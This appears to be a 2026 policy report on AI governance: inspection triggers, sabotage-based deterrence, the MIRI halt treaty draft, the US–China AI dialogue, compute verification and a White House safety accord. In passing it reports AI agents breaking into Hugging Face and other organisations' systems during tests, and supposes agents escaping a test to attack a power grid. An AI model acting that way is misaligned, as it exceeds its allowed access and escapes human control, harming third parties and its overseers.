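Inspections could bypass the council if monitoring data triggered them. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, published by Uppsala University in June 2026, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari propose a global network that would monitor electricity grids, chip exports and the use of cloud services. An unusual pattern of compute use would automatically trigger an inspection. They propose this because states have tended not to request challenge inspections of violators backed by a great power.

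A database of 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015 lists 99 compliance mechanisms. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other 95 percent of the time. Treaties with many members used inspectors from an international organisation 47 percent of the time, and these inspectors were eight to nine times as likely to use remote monitoring. The MIRI draft mixes the two models. It is open to every state, but American and Chinese inspectors approve the training runs.

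An automatic trigger for inspections would improve the MIRI draft only if it also replaced the council's vote. In a two-member council, the United States would probably be willing to accuse China, but China could still veto the inspection. If the treaty required every state to admit inspectors whenever the trigger was met, both governments would give up their veto before knowing which of them would need it.

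The trigger would then have to be very reliable. If a country has 300 monitored sites and accepts 20 inspections a year, each site can cause a false alarm only about once in 15 years. A more sensitive trigger would use up the quota on compliant sites, while a less sensitive one would miss small violations. Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave the calibration to later work. Governments would probably argue about the calibration much as they argued about three inspections or seven, but they could settle it once in the treaty instead of case by case.

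An automatic system also covers only the sites that appear in its data, so a hidden data centre with its own power supply might never trigger it. Inspections also need staff, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

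In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed relying on the threat of sabotage instead of a ban. If a state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would disable the project, and expecting this should deter any state from trying. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The sabotage could escalate from covert interference with a training run to cyberattacks and finally to strikes on data centres.

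This approach needs excellent intelligence about rival states, but no signatures or inspectors. Each state must know where its rivals' large data centres are, which satellites can largely show. It must also know how close their developers are to an AI that can improve itself without much human help. Judging that requires information about algorithms and test results inside a company, which satellites cannot provide.

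A state might therefore recognise the danger too late, especially if the decisive advance comes from a better algorithm. Defenders of the idea can answer that AI companies have thousands of employees and that intelligence agencies are good at infiltrating organisations of that size. A would-be violator also cannot be sure what its rivals have seen, which may be enough to deter it.

Sabotage might also fail to stop a project. A developer can copy its weights to another site, and a government that expects attacks will spread out its data centres or bury them. A delay could be enough if the saboteur can strike again, but repeated sabotage would amount to a permanent low-level conflict, and each attack would give the victim another reason to hide its work.

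The approach also invites mistakes because it has no agreed limit like 10^24 FLOP to separate an ordinary new product from a bid for dominance. Suppose each of two states has a 5 percent chance every year of wrongly concluding that the other is about to build superintelligence. Over ten years, the chance of at least one mistake is 64 percent. If inspections cut each state's yearly chance to 1 percent, the ten-year chance falls to 18 percent. Supporters can point out that a state in doubt could begin with mild sabotage, and that fear of escalation helped keep the nuclear powers from attacking each other. These points are more reassuring if a mistake would lead to a corrupted training run than if it would lead to a missile strike.

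The two proposals overlap, since the MIRI draft also relies on sabotage as a last resort. In his talk, Scher used the escalation ladder from *Superintelligence Strategy* as an example of possible enforcement. A treaty would add a known limit and a way for an innocent state to clear itself. The threat of sabotage might persuade a reluctant state to sign.

### Who would accept the cost

Under the halt, companies could keep using existing models to answer questions or write code, and factories could keep making chips, although the council might cap production. Scher and colleagues accept that the world would forgo the benefits of stronger AI, that industry and financial markets would suffer, and that the United States would give up its lead.

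Scher compares the financial stakes with those of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty restricting chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The market for those chemicals was worth around $10 billion, while Nvidia alone was worth $4 trillion when he spoke. A market's size and a company's value are different measures, but the gap suggests how much more strongly the AI industry could resist a treaty.

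Letting existing models run is safe only if they cannot do much to advance AI. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues saw no clear sign that they could, but the September 2026 proposal for a pause based on breakout time already calls for deleting the strongest models. If existing models could substantially speed up AI research, a treaty would have to control how people use them as well as what developers train. Scher and colleagues warn that this would require more invasive monitoring.

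A simple model shows why the leader and the follower would see the treaty differently. Suppose a state values winning the race at 1, losing it at −1 and a halt at 0, and considers a catastrophe K times as bad as losing. If q is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and w is the state's chance of winning if it does not, racing is worth

(1 − q)(2w − 1) − qK

A leader that has a 70 percent chance of winning and puts the risk of catastrophe at 10 percent prefers the halt if a catastrophe is more than 3.6 times as bad as losing. If it puts the risk at 1 percent, a catastrophe has to be about 40 times as bad. A follower with a 30 percent chance of winning prefers the halt even if it sees no risk of catastrophe, because it expects to lose.

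The leader's decision therefore depends mainly on how dangerous it believes superintelligence to be. Scher and colleagues reason similarly. They write that neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt as of mid-2025, but they believe government leaders would act if they understood the risk.

The model leaves out trust. A follower might expect the leader to cheat or withdraw later and then resume the race with more chips. The draft tries to deter withdrawal. A state must give 12 months' notice and hand over or destroy all its large clusters before it leaves, and it remains subject to Protective Actions afterwards.

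A government that wanted to resume the race would probably ignore these conditions. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the problem and cite North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building nuclear weapons despite sanctions. They mention stronger measures, such as switches that would let each side permanently disable the other's chips, but leave them out of the draft.

### How the halt would end

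The agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it once researchers have a years-long record of solving problems in alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and experts agree that the researchers' methods would work on superintelligence. They would also want strong controls against misuse and an internationally monitored project to build superintelligence. They leave the exact conditions open.

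One objection is that AI systems could do the safety research themselves, so a short pause would be enough. Scher and colleagues answer that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, while systems strong enough to solve it may already be dangerous. They grant that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they want governments to prepare for a long halt because leaders could end it early if the problem proved easier than expected.

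Another objection is that a system for tracking chips and researchers could serve authoritarian governments. The paper proposing the treaty replies that the alternative is worse, because without a halt perhaps one to ten people would end up controlling the first superintelligence. That answer is reasonable for the early years but less convincing for a halt that lasts decades, because both council members would have to agree to lift the limits. Either could keep the halt in place after the danger had passed, for instance because it expected to lose the race that would follow.

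## The US–China AI dialogue of 2026 and the verification it still lacks

Nobody has tried the MIRI draft's six-stage path to a halt, but in 2026 the American and Chinese governments took a few steps that resemble its beginning. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and discussed AI each time. The two governments set up a dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, and Trump's officials reported further verbal promises. Neither government has announced any way of checking whether the other keeps its promises.

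### What each side says they agreed

US and Chinese officials had already met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and later that year Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the September summit, calls the Lima statement the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries up to then. The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of administration in Washington.

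Beijing announced a new AI dialogue as a formal outcome of the May summit, but Washington at first published no matching statement. According to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, the leaders had discussed the idea in May without formalising it. On 20 September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York, then told reporters that the dialogue now existed. Bessent had also proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security.

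The Washington summit followed a few days later, and the two accounts of it largely match. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes a White House fact sheet that lists a channel for incidents and a dialogue on "risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November. Both governments confirmed the channel, and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

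The United States and China differed over what to call the technology. The White House claimed that both countries would use Trump's term "super intelligence", or SI. A Chinese spokesperson said only that Beijing respects the American wording, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. The name matters little for a hotline, but a treaty that limits superintelligence has to define it. After the Shenzhen meeting, Trump said that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence but not its definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

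The accounts of Shenzhen differ more, because only Trump described an agreement. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), relaying the state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi said on 19 November that the two countries should coordinate more closely to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". BigGo Finance, a news aggregator, calls them "minimum guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that nobody has explained what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

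Bessent reported a more specific promise that day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes him as saying that humans should always take part in "any military decisions" an AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The first rule would require a human to be involved when a drone picks a target, while the second might let the drone pick its own. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the promise does not appear in any written statement released after the talks, so no text shows which rule the leaders meant.

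### Warnings that depend on the sender

The incident channel works only if the state with the incident decides to use it. Bessent has said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its models. But neither side has publicly named the people who would staff the channel or explained what happens after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, wrote in September that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to warrant a warning. In July, a swarm of about 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It is not publicly known whether a similar incident would oblige Washington to warn Beijing.

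In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel, a former US diplomat, recalls that when a Chinese balloon drifted over the United States in 2023, the US defence secretary tried to reach his counterpart on a crisis hotline, and the Chinese military did not connect the call. Kimmel also notes that China suspended several military, law enforcement and climate talks in 2022 after the Speaker of the House, Nancy Pelosi, visited Taiwan. An AI channel could likewise be ignored or suspended during a dispute that has nothing to do with AI.

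Still, in some incidents both sides would want the channel to work. Suppose AI agents escape from an American company's test and attack a Chinese power grid. Beijing might take this for an attack by the US government, and Washington would want to explain quickly that it had not ordered one. But a government that had ordered the attack would say the same, so even a hotline would eventually need some form of verification, such as giving Beijing records from the company's servers.

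IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes some of the missing parts, including a coordinating group with subgroups for technical officials, industry and cybersecurity, and a way for the two sides to consult after an incident and review what happened. The proposal is modeled on an existing forum in which the two militaries discuss encounters at sea.

Human control of military decisions is harder to check than an incident report. A satellite can photograph a missile launch but not the decision behind it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the AI recommends. An officer who approves every recommendation within two seconds would satisfy the promise as Bessent described it. As an example of how such promises fail, Kimmel cites the two governments' 2015 promise not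 to steal trade secrets through hacking "with the intent" of helping their companies. It did not last, and neither side trusted the other to judge intent.

### Why the commitments are modest

A state risks little by making a small commitment that the other side ignores. If it sends warnings and never receives any, it has given away some information, but if it caps its training runs while its rival cheats, it could lose the race. Vice President Vance raised this concern when asked about pausing dangerous AI development. He said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well (quoted in Cankaya and colleagues).

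Beijing has objected to measures that would restrict its ability to catch up, a reason for caution that the model in the previous section left out. That model predicted instead that a follower would welcome a halt because it expects to lose the race. Trump made a similar claim in September, telling reporters that Beijing wanted to stop American progress because the United States was far ahead. Kimmel compares China's position to its approach to nuclear weapons, where it appears to be racing for parity instead of negotiating limits from behind. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) openly argues that three-way nuclear talks would be neither fair nor realistic while China's arsenal is so much smaller than the other two.

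In the model, a halt was worth 0 to both sides, but a follower may expect a halt to make its disadvantage permanent. Suppose China values a halt at −0.5, halfway between an even outcome and defeat. If it has a 30 percent chance of winning and puts the risk of catastrophe at 10 percent, it will prefer the race unless a catastrophe is more than 1.4 times as bad as losing. If it puts the risk at 1 percent, a catastrophe has to be more than ten times as bad as losing. A follower, like a leader, therefore has to believe in the danger before it will accept a halt, though it needs less persuading.

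American chip policy makes this harder. The Commerce Department issued its rule on rented chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. According to the Bloomberg story *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, published in Mint, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, so the official who leads the dialogue with China also oversees restrictions on China's computing. Cui Fan, a Chinese professor of trade, told Global Times that the United States seems to want joint management of the risks while keeping its technological lead. A social media account affiliated with Chinese state television has warned that safety talks could become another way to contain China, according to The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026).

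The same article argues for keeping safety talks separate from the economic contest. Bessent took the same position when he said that human control of military operations has nothing to do with competition. This separation seems possible for an alert channel or a rule about weapons. It would be much harder for a treaty that limits compute, because American export officials and treaty inspectors would be counting the same chips.

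Neither leader has much political room at home to agree to more. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections on 3 November, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, and one analyst told CNA that Trump can now deliver less of what he promises. Trump has long argued that regulating AI would help China win, and at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen he again rejected anything that would "control or stifle" the technology. His cabinet is also divided over selling chips to China, which the Commerce secretary favours and Bessent is more wary of. A formal treaty would need 67 votes in the Senate. A spoken understanding would avoid that vote, but the next president could easily drop it.

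Talks about communication carry little risk for Xi. In July he called for AI to stay under human control but criticised "overstretching the national security concept", a phrase aimed at policies such as export controls. An alert channel lets him support safety without accepting a limit designed by the United States. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, adds that the November meeting let Xi show that China could keep relations with Washington steady while hosting a regional summit.

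Both governments also lack an agency that could carry out anything larger. Asia Society describes a gap between expertise and authority. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has the most experience in testing advanced models, but it can't block a release, and companies cooperate voluntarily. An executive order of June 2026 encourages but doesn't require developers to give the government up to 30 days of access before release, mainly for classified tests of hacking ability. In China, several ministries and security agencies share responsibility for AI, but none has clear authority to evaluate the most advanced models. Asia Society expects a working arrangement to take at least one to two years to build, and to combine technical exchanges with political oversight rather than take the form of a single treaty.

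Testing is a reasonable place to start. Shortly before Shenzhen, Bessent said the dialogue would include sharing testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Asia Society suggests that chemical, biological and nuclear misuse may be the easiest subject, since neither government wants such knowledge to spread to third parties. The United States already has some experience, since its nuclear agency and laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024. The Chinese side has less to compare. The research group Concordia AI found that only five of China's ten leading developers had published safety results with any release over the past year.

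### Giving notice of large training runs

The next step up is the bargain mentioned in the first section, which would require advance notice of large training runs without capping them. Daley set it out in War on the Rocks in August 2026. Any run above a set amount of compute would be a violation unless the developer had declared it beforehand.

Each country's law would require AI laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A joint secretariat would receive a narrow set of these records and compare them with chip inventories. If it found a discrepancy, it could ask for supervised access to the site. The two governments would agree in advance what counts as a serious breach and what the consequences would be. Daley considers only two countries for simplicity, but points out that a real system would also need help from other countries that host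 the chips.

Advance notice of a training run can give the other government much more warning. A run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 H100s lasts 29 days at the efficiency assumed in earlier examples. If the developer has to declare it 60 days before it starts, the other government knows 89 days before the model is finished. If the developer hides the run and monitors need 15 days to find it, the other government has 14 days' warning.

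Both sides gain from this only under certain conditions. Let w be a state's chance of making the next big advance before its rival. If it does come first, giving notice costs it A, the advantage it would have had from surprise. If the rival comes first, receiving notice saves it S, the cost of being surprised. Monitoring also exposes secrets, at a cost of L. The state gains from the bargain when

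(1 − w)S > wA + L

Suppose first that leads are short. Surprise is then worth little to the winner (A = 1) but forces the loser into an expensive emergency effort (S = 2), and the loss from exposed secrets is 0.2. A state accepts if its chance of being first is below 60 percent, so both states accept if the favourite's chance is below that level.

If whoever comes first stays ahead for good, one side's gain from surprise is the other's loss, so A and S are equal. If both are 5 and L is still 0.2, a state accepts only if its chance of coming first is below 48 percent, so the follower would sign and the leader would refuse. The numbers are invented, but the result fits Daley's distinction between temporary and permanent leads. He adds that mutual warning is attractive only if a state loses more from emergency mobilisation than it gains from concealment. Trump's remark in November that "Whoever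 wins SI wins" suggests that he expects the winner's lead to last.

A notice might also speed up the race, because a government that learns of a rival's training run could respond with a larger one. Supporters can reply that governments already race on guesses, which may speed up the race more than the truth would. Which effect is stronger probably depends on what the declarations reveal. A government could infer little about the finished model's abilities from a compute figure alone.

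Either government would have to collect the information before it could make such declarations. California and New York do not ask developers for their compute figures, and Asia Society describes US powers to monitor the most advanced models as practically nonexistent. The analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* that Chinese regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms behind a public AI service. But those powers apply only if the company offers the service to the public, so they are a poor basis for declaring a training run whose model stays inside a laboratory or an army. China's newest safety framework recommends safety checks during training and lists risks such as models escaping their test environments, but it is only guidance.

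### Access that proves compliance also exposes secrets

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman made a well-known argument about the term L in the formula when they asked why arms control is so rare. They argue that a state will not accept a limit unless it can see whether its rival complies, but the access needed to show compliance can also reveal weaknesses that an enemy could exploit in a later crisis or war. If the inspecting side needs more access than the inspected side will tolerate, no agreement is possible, even when both would prefer to have the limit.

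In the example of short leads, L was 0.2, and both states accepted the bargain if they were fairly evenly matched. If monitoring exposes more, so that L is 0.5, a state gains from the bargain only if its chance of being first is below 50 percent. The two states' chances can't both be below 50 percent, so at least one would refuse, although nothing else has changed. A less intrusive method of verification could make the bargain possible again.

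According to Coe and Vaynman, the problem is worst where a state can't see enough from outside and inspectors would have to enter sites that do both permitted and forbidden work. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe contrast missile silos with biotechnology. Silos are large, fixed and distinctive, so a rival can count them from space. A fermenter, the tank in which microbes multiply, may be making beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and an inspector who checks which one it is may see a company's valuable manufacturing processes. Daley points out that AI training clusters have something in common with both technologies.

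| | Missile silos | AI training clusters | Biotechnology |
|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders can see | The silos themselves | Large buildings, power and cooling, but not the work | Very little |
| Other uses of the same equipment | Hardly any | Research, commercial products, intelligence and military work | Food, medicine and research |
| What inspectors might learn by accident | Little that satellites have not shown | Speed of mobilisation, bottlenecks, training methods | Commercial processes and defensive research |

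The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons, but it still has no standing body to verify compliance. The Soviet Union joined it and then ran a large secret weapons programme for years. Governments later tried to negotiate a protocol that would have added inspections, but the talks failed. Daley is cautious about why they failed, because the negotiators also disagreed over commercial secrets, biodefence research and export controls. The nature of the technology made each of those disputes harder to settle.

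This precedent is discouraging for a promise such as human control of military AI, which is about as hard to observe as the contents of a fermenter, but it is less discouraging for large training runs. A fermenter that could make a weapon can be small and cheap, while a run of 10^26 FLOP within a month needs about 100,000 H100s, and satellites can find a building large enough to hold them. This advantage shrinks as better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to reach a given capability.

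AI also makes it riskier for a state to give inspectors access, because it is good at drawing conclusions from scraps of data. Daley gives several examples. A series of simple reports on chip use may show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of outages may show how reliable a country's data centres are. If an analyst adds satellite images, job advertisements and published papers, even a narrow report can point to a release date. The inspected state also has to consider what better AI systems will be able to learn from the stored reports in five or ten years.

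The wish for early warning makes this worse. In the first section's example, governments needed 20 days to respond to a 29-day run, so monitors had less than nine days to find it. Monthly reports would come too late. Weekly reports could be just in time, but they would give the other side 52 readings a year, instead of 12, of when a laboratory is busy.

### Separating the evidence from the secret

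Daley proposes a design requirement he calls filterability. The verification system should give inspectors the evidence that a state is complying but be built to keep the surrounding secrets from them, because a promise to ignore what they see is not enough. The inspected state must also be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on.

Ideally, verification would produce only a yes-or-no answer. If a data centre released only a weekly signed statement that no undeclared run had passed the threshold, the other government would learn whether the rule was being followed and very little else. It is hard to make that statement trustworthy without showing the records behind it.

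Cryptography offers a way to do this in principle. An article in Lawfare describes how one party can run an agreed program on its private data and prove the result to another party without revealing the data. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, also argues that an outsider can confirm that something happened without learning anything about the model's weights or training data.

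One verification method, confidential computing, already works in some cases. A chip runs a program in a sealed area that other software on the machine can't read, and it signs a statement of which program it ran. Recent Nvidia chips such as the H100 support this. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative considers the method usable today, on a limited scale, for computations that are not very sensitive. For the most sensitive work, it expects that data centres will first need serious investment in security. China would also have to trust signatures from chips that an American company designed.

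The methods from the earlier section on chip records meet the requirement to different degrees. Cankaya and colleagues' traffic recorder comes closest, though the number and timing of its hashes might still show when a cluster is busy, unless the device sends them at a constant rate. Inspectors who check the links between pods see the building's layout. Re-running part of a declared job keeps the job's secrets only if the trusted cluster is secure. A skilled analyst could also learn something about the work from a sensor that reads a chip's electric current, so it matters who holds the readings.

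No one has yet shown that any of these could keep a secret from a hostile state. Daley calls it conjecture whether monitoring of advanced AI ever could. That seems right for a complete monitoring system but too cautious for the simplest claims, because a state can already show that a cable is missing or a building has no power without revealing what its chips were computing the week before.

### Turning a goal into a claim that someone can check

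Five days after the Shenzhen meeting, the Safe AI Forum, which brings together AI experts from different countries, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a study of what the two governments could verify. Its 12 authors include scholars from China, the United States and Europe. The study draws on earlier cooperation between states to consider the possibilities and limits of verification, then examines how to turn a general goal into a concrete claim that an outsider can check.

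The guardrails that Trump announced would need to be restated as claims that a monitor could check. An inspector could not confirm a goal such as "AI should stay under human control", but could use records to check a claim such as "this data centre ran no undeclared job above 10^26 FLOP in October". Baker and colleagues give another example, a rule that developers widely deploy a powerful model only after someone has evaluated its risks to international security. To check compliance, a monitor would need to know that the developer ran an agreed test before the release, and that the tested model is the one customers are using. A hash of the weights could establish that the models are the same without revealing the weights.

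The claims that a treaty verifies never fully capture its goal. A developer can pass the agreed test and still release a dangerous model, or stay below 10^26 FLOP and still produce a model with capabilities no one expected. Negotiators may be tempted to choose claims that are easy to check over claims that matter, as they did in 1963 when they left underground tests out of the Partial Test Ban Treaty.

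Shih and colleagues discuss three ways to check claims, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Judging by the names, the first relies on people with access, such as inspectors and auditors, the second on mathematical or cryptographic proof, and the third on equipment in and around the data centre. The table uses the October claim as an illustration and is not from the paper.

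| Approach | How it could support the claim | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Auditors compare the operator's job records with its chip register | They see secrets, and the records may be false |
| Proof | Chips sign a statement about each job, and a program adds up the compute | It covers only chips that take part |
| Infrastructure | Devices on the cables or power supply measure activity | Readings may be ambiguous or reveal too much |

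Shih and colleagues call the approaches complementary, and the table suggests why. Auditors walking through a building can find a hall full of unregistered chips that a signed statement would not reveal, but they need help from signatures or sensors to tell what the registered chips are computing. Each approach can also be less intrusive when verification does not depend on it alone.

They stress that the mechanisms are at different stages of development and that practical arrangements will need more research, testing and contact with officials and companies. They also consider how the two countries could do that research in a way both trust, which matters because a device that one side developed alone would look to the other like a spying tool. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) had already identified verification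 as one of the more suitable subjects for joint work, since it need not make anyone's AI more capable. The Institute for Progress, which wants the United States to keep its lead in AI, recommends using the official dialogue to prepare verification measures.

Joint research would not commit either government to a limit, so it suits the present political mood. It might also take years, and politicians would still have to settle how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement and what response would deter violations. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their review of eight proposals covers neither question. Trump and Xi plan to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where tariffs are likely to take up much of their time. They could still give the dialogue a small task that can succeed or fail visibly, such as a joint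 test of one monitoring device at one data centre in each country.

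## Pause campaigns from the 2023 open letter to the 2026 White House accord

Since 2023 scientists, campaigners and, more recently, the staff and leaders of AI companies have publicly called for a pause, a ban or slower development. These demands go much further than the incident alerts that American and Chinese officials were discussing in the same period. The appeals are far shorter than a draft treaty, but each implies a series of steps by which it would reduce risk, and the same steps tend to be missing.

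### Four appeals

The public debate began with *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Fortune (2023) noted that the letter did not explain how the pause would be verified. The six months were meant for laboratories and outside experts to agree on shared safety protocols, and for developers to help governments set up regulators and track large pools of computing power.

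The institute's October 2025 statement, reproduced in full in a forum post, *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025), is a single sentence. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably. A signatory writing in Asia Times stressed that, unlike the 2023 letter, the statement called for a global ban with no end date. The Future of Life Institute soon counted almost 65,000 signatures, including those of eight Nobel laureates and political figures as far apart as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice.

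In July 2026 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking governments to "pace" the development of the most advanced AI. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, followed with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he set out three steps: independent evaluators working inside the companies, coordination between companies on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to having the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

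| Appeal | What it asked for | Of whom | How it was to happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 letter | No training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | AI laboratories, then governments | A voluntary pause, or a government moratorium if laboratories refused |
| October 2025 statement | No superintelligence until it is safe and the public accepts it | Nobody in particular | Not stated |
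| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | A managed pace of frontier development | Governments | Government action |
| Amodei's essay, September 2026 | A slower pace | AI companies and governments | Evaluators inside companies, coordination between companies, global cooperation |

Amodei's essay is the only one of the four with a first step that its author could take alone, so it starts out more practical than the others. It ends up less practical because it relies on "global cooperation" to solve all the difficult problems described in the earlier sections.

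### What followed

No leading laboratory announced a pause in 2023. That July the White House obtained voluntary commitments from seven companies, and Tech Brew's *The problem with Big Tech's voluntary AI safety commitments* (2023) reported experts' complaint that the agreement lacked enforcement. In November, governments at a British summit issued the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, which Meyer (2023) called "no game changer" but "a solid start". Neither document limited what anyone could train. The letter may have helped put AI risk on the agenda, but so did ChatGPT, released four months earlier, and nobody can separate the two effects.

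No government has adopted the prohibition that the 2025 statement called for. The MIRI draft treaty appeared a month after the statement, and MIRI's *Summary* presents it as the kind of agreement that many people had demanded. But the statement can't have prompted the draft, because Scher was already describing the draft's main limits in August.

Seventeen days after Amodei's essay, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The essay is one possible reason, but two others coincided with it. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* points to the summer's incidents in which OpenAI and Anthropic models broke into outside systems during tests. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) mentions voters' growing concern before the midterm elections.

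In October 2026, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter announced Team Human, a public movement that demands an international agreement to slow AI down (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

### What the accord says

The accord is a one-page document with the subtitle "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, and Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes it at length. It describes four layers of control:

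- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and that keep it from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and sees that the company fixes any problems

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That is harsh on the four layers, which are sensible management, but accurate about pace, since none of them limits how fast a company may develop AI or sets a point at which it must stop. The accord keeps only one of Amodei's three steps, outside evaluation, and an external auditor who carries out assessments may see much less than an evaluator who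 works inside the company every day.

US law already sets a test for agreements in which a company promises to reduce a national security risk. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign purchases of American companies and can require such agreements, which must be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce. A former CFIUS official applies these three criteria to the accord in Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, and concludes that it contains promising ideas but leaves others to create the conditions that would make them work.

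The article's best evidence is the accord's wording. The accord says that "we believe each company should implement" the four layers. A government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should", because nobody can show that a company has breached a commitment worded that way. A CFIUS agreement would use "shall". According to the article, "will" appears only near the end of the accord, where the companies say they will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices.

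The accord's closing sentence is firmer than this account suggests. In it, six named companies publicly promise to carry out the controls and audits: "each of our companies are committed to doing this". But the promise has no date and no measure of success, so a company could spend years preparing to carry it out without breaking it.

| Criterion | What the accord offers | What a CFIUS lawyer would ask |
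|---|---|---|
| Effective | Controls, and a duty to fix problems | Which findings would stop a training run or a release? |
| Verifiable | An external auditor | Who chooses the auditor, what may the auditor see, and against which standard? |
| Monitorable | Reports to a board committee | Does anyone outside the company receive them, and how often? |
| Enforceable | Nothing stated | Who may act on a breach, and what can they impose? |

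The events of summer 2026 cast doubt on whether the accord will be effective. The blog post *Incumbent Advantage* notes that every frontier laboratory already had safety teams, external evaluators and some board oversight before signing the accord. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore had most of the four layers in some form when their models broke into other organisations' systems. The accord might still help if it strengthened weak layers, but it does not define "robust".

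Verification depends almost entirely on the auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a single method of testing. According to PYMNTS, companies need not publish the results, so an outsider could confirm that an auditor exists but not what the auditor found. Wheeler (2026) similarly objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

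The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* offers the best defence. Letting laboratories choose their auditors avoids a slow licensing system, and their public promises may be enforceable, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can punish companies that break them. Companies also choose and pay their own financial auditors, but those auditors follow common accounting standards and answer to a regulator. AI auditing does not yet have common standards or a regulator.

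The FTC's power is also too narrow to support the argument. The agency could probably act against a company that falsely claimed to have an external auditor, but it would struggle to act against one that hired a lenient auditor, because the accord doesn't commit companies to a particular auditing standard. A company that publicly left the accord would no longer be deceiving anyone. The day after the signing, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, but the investigation had begun weeks earlier, so it was not based on the accord.

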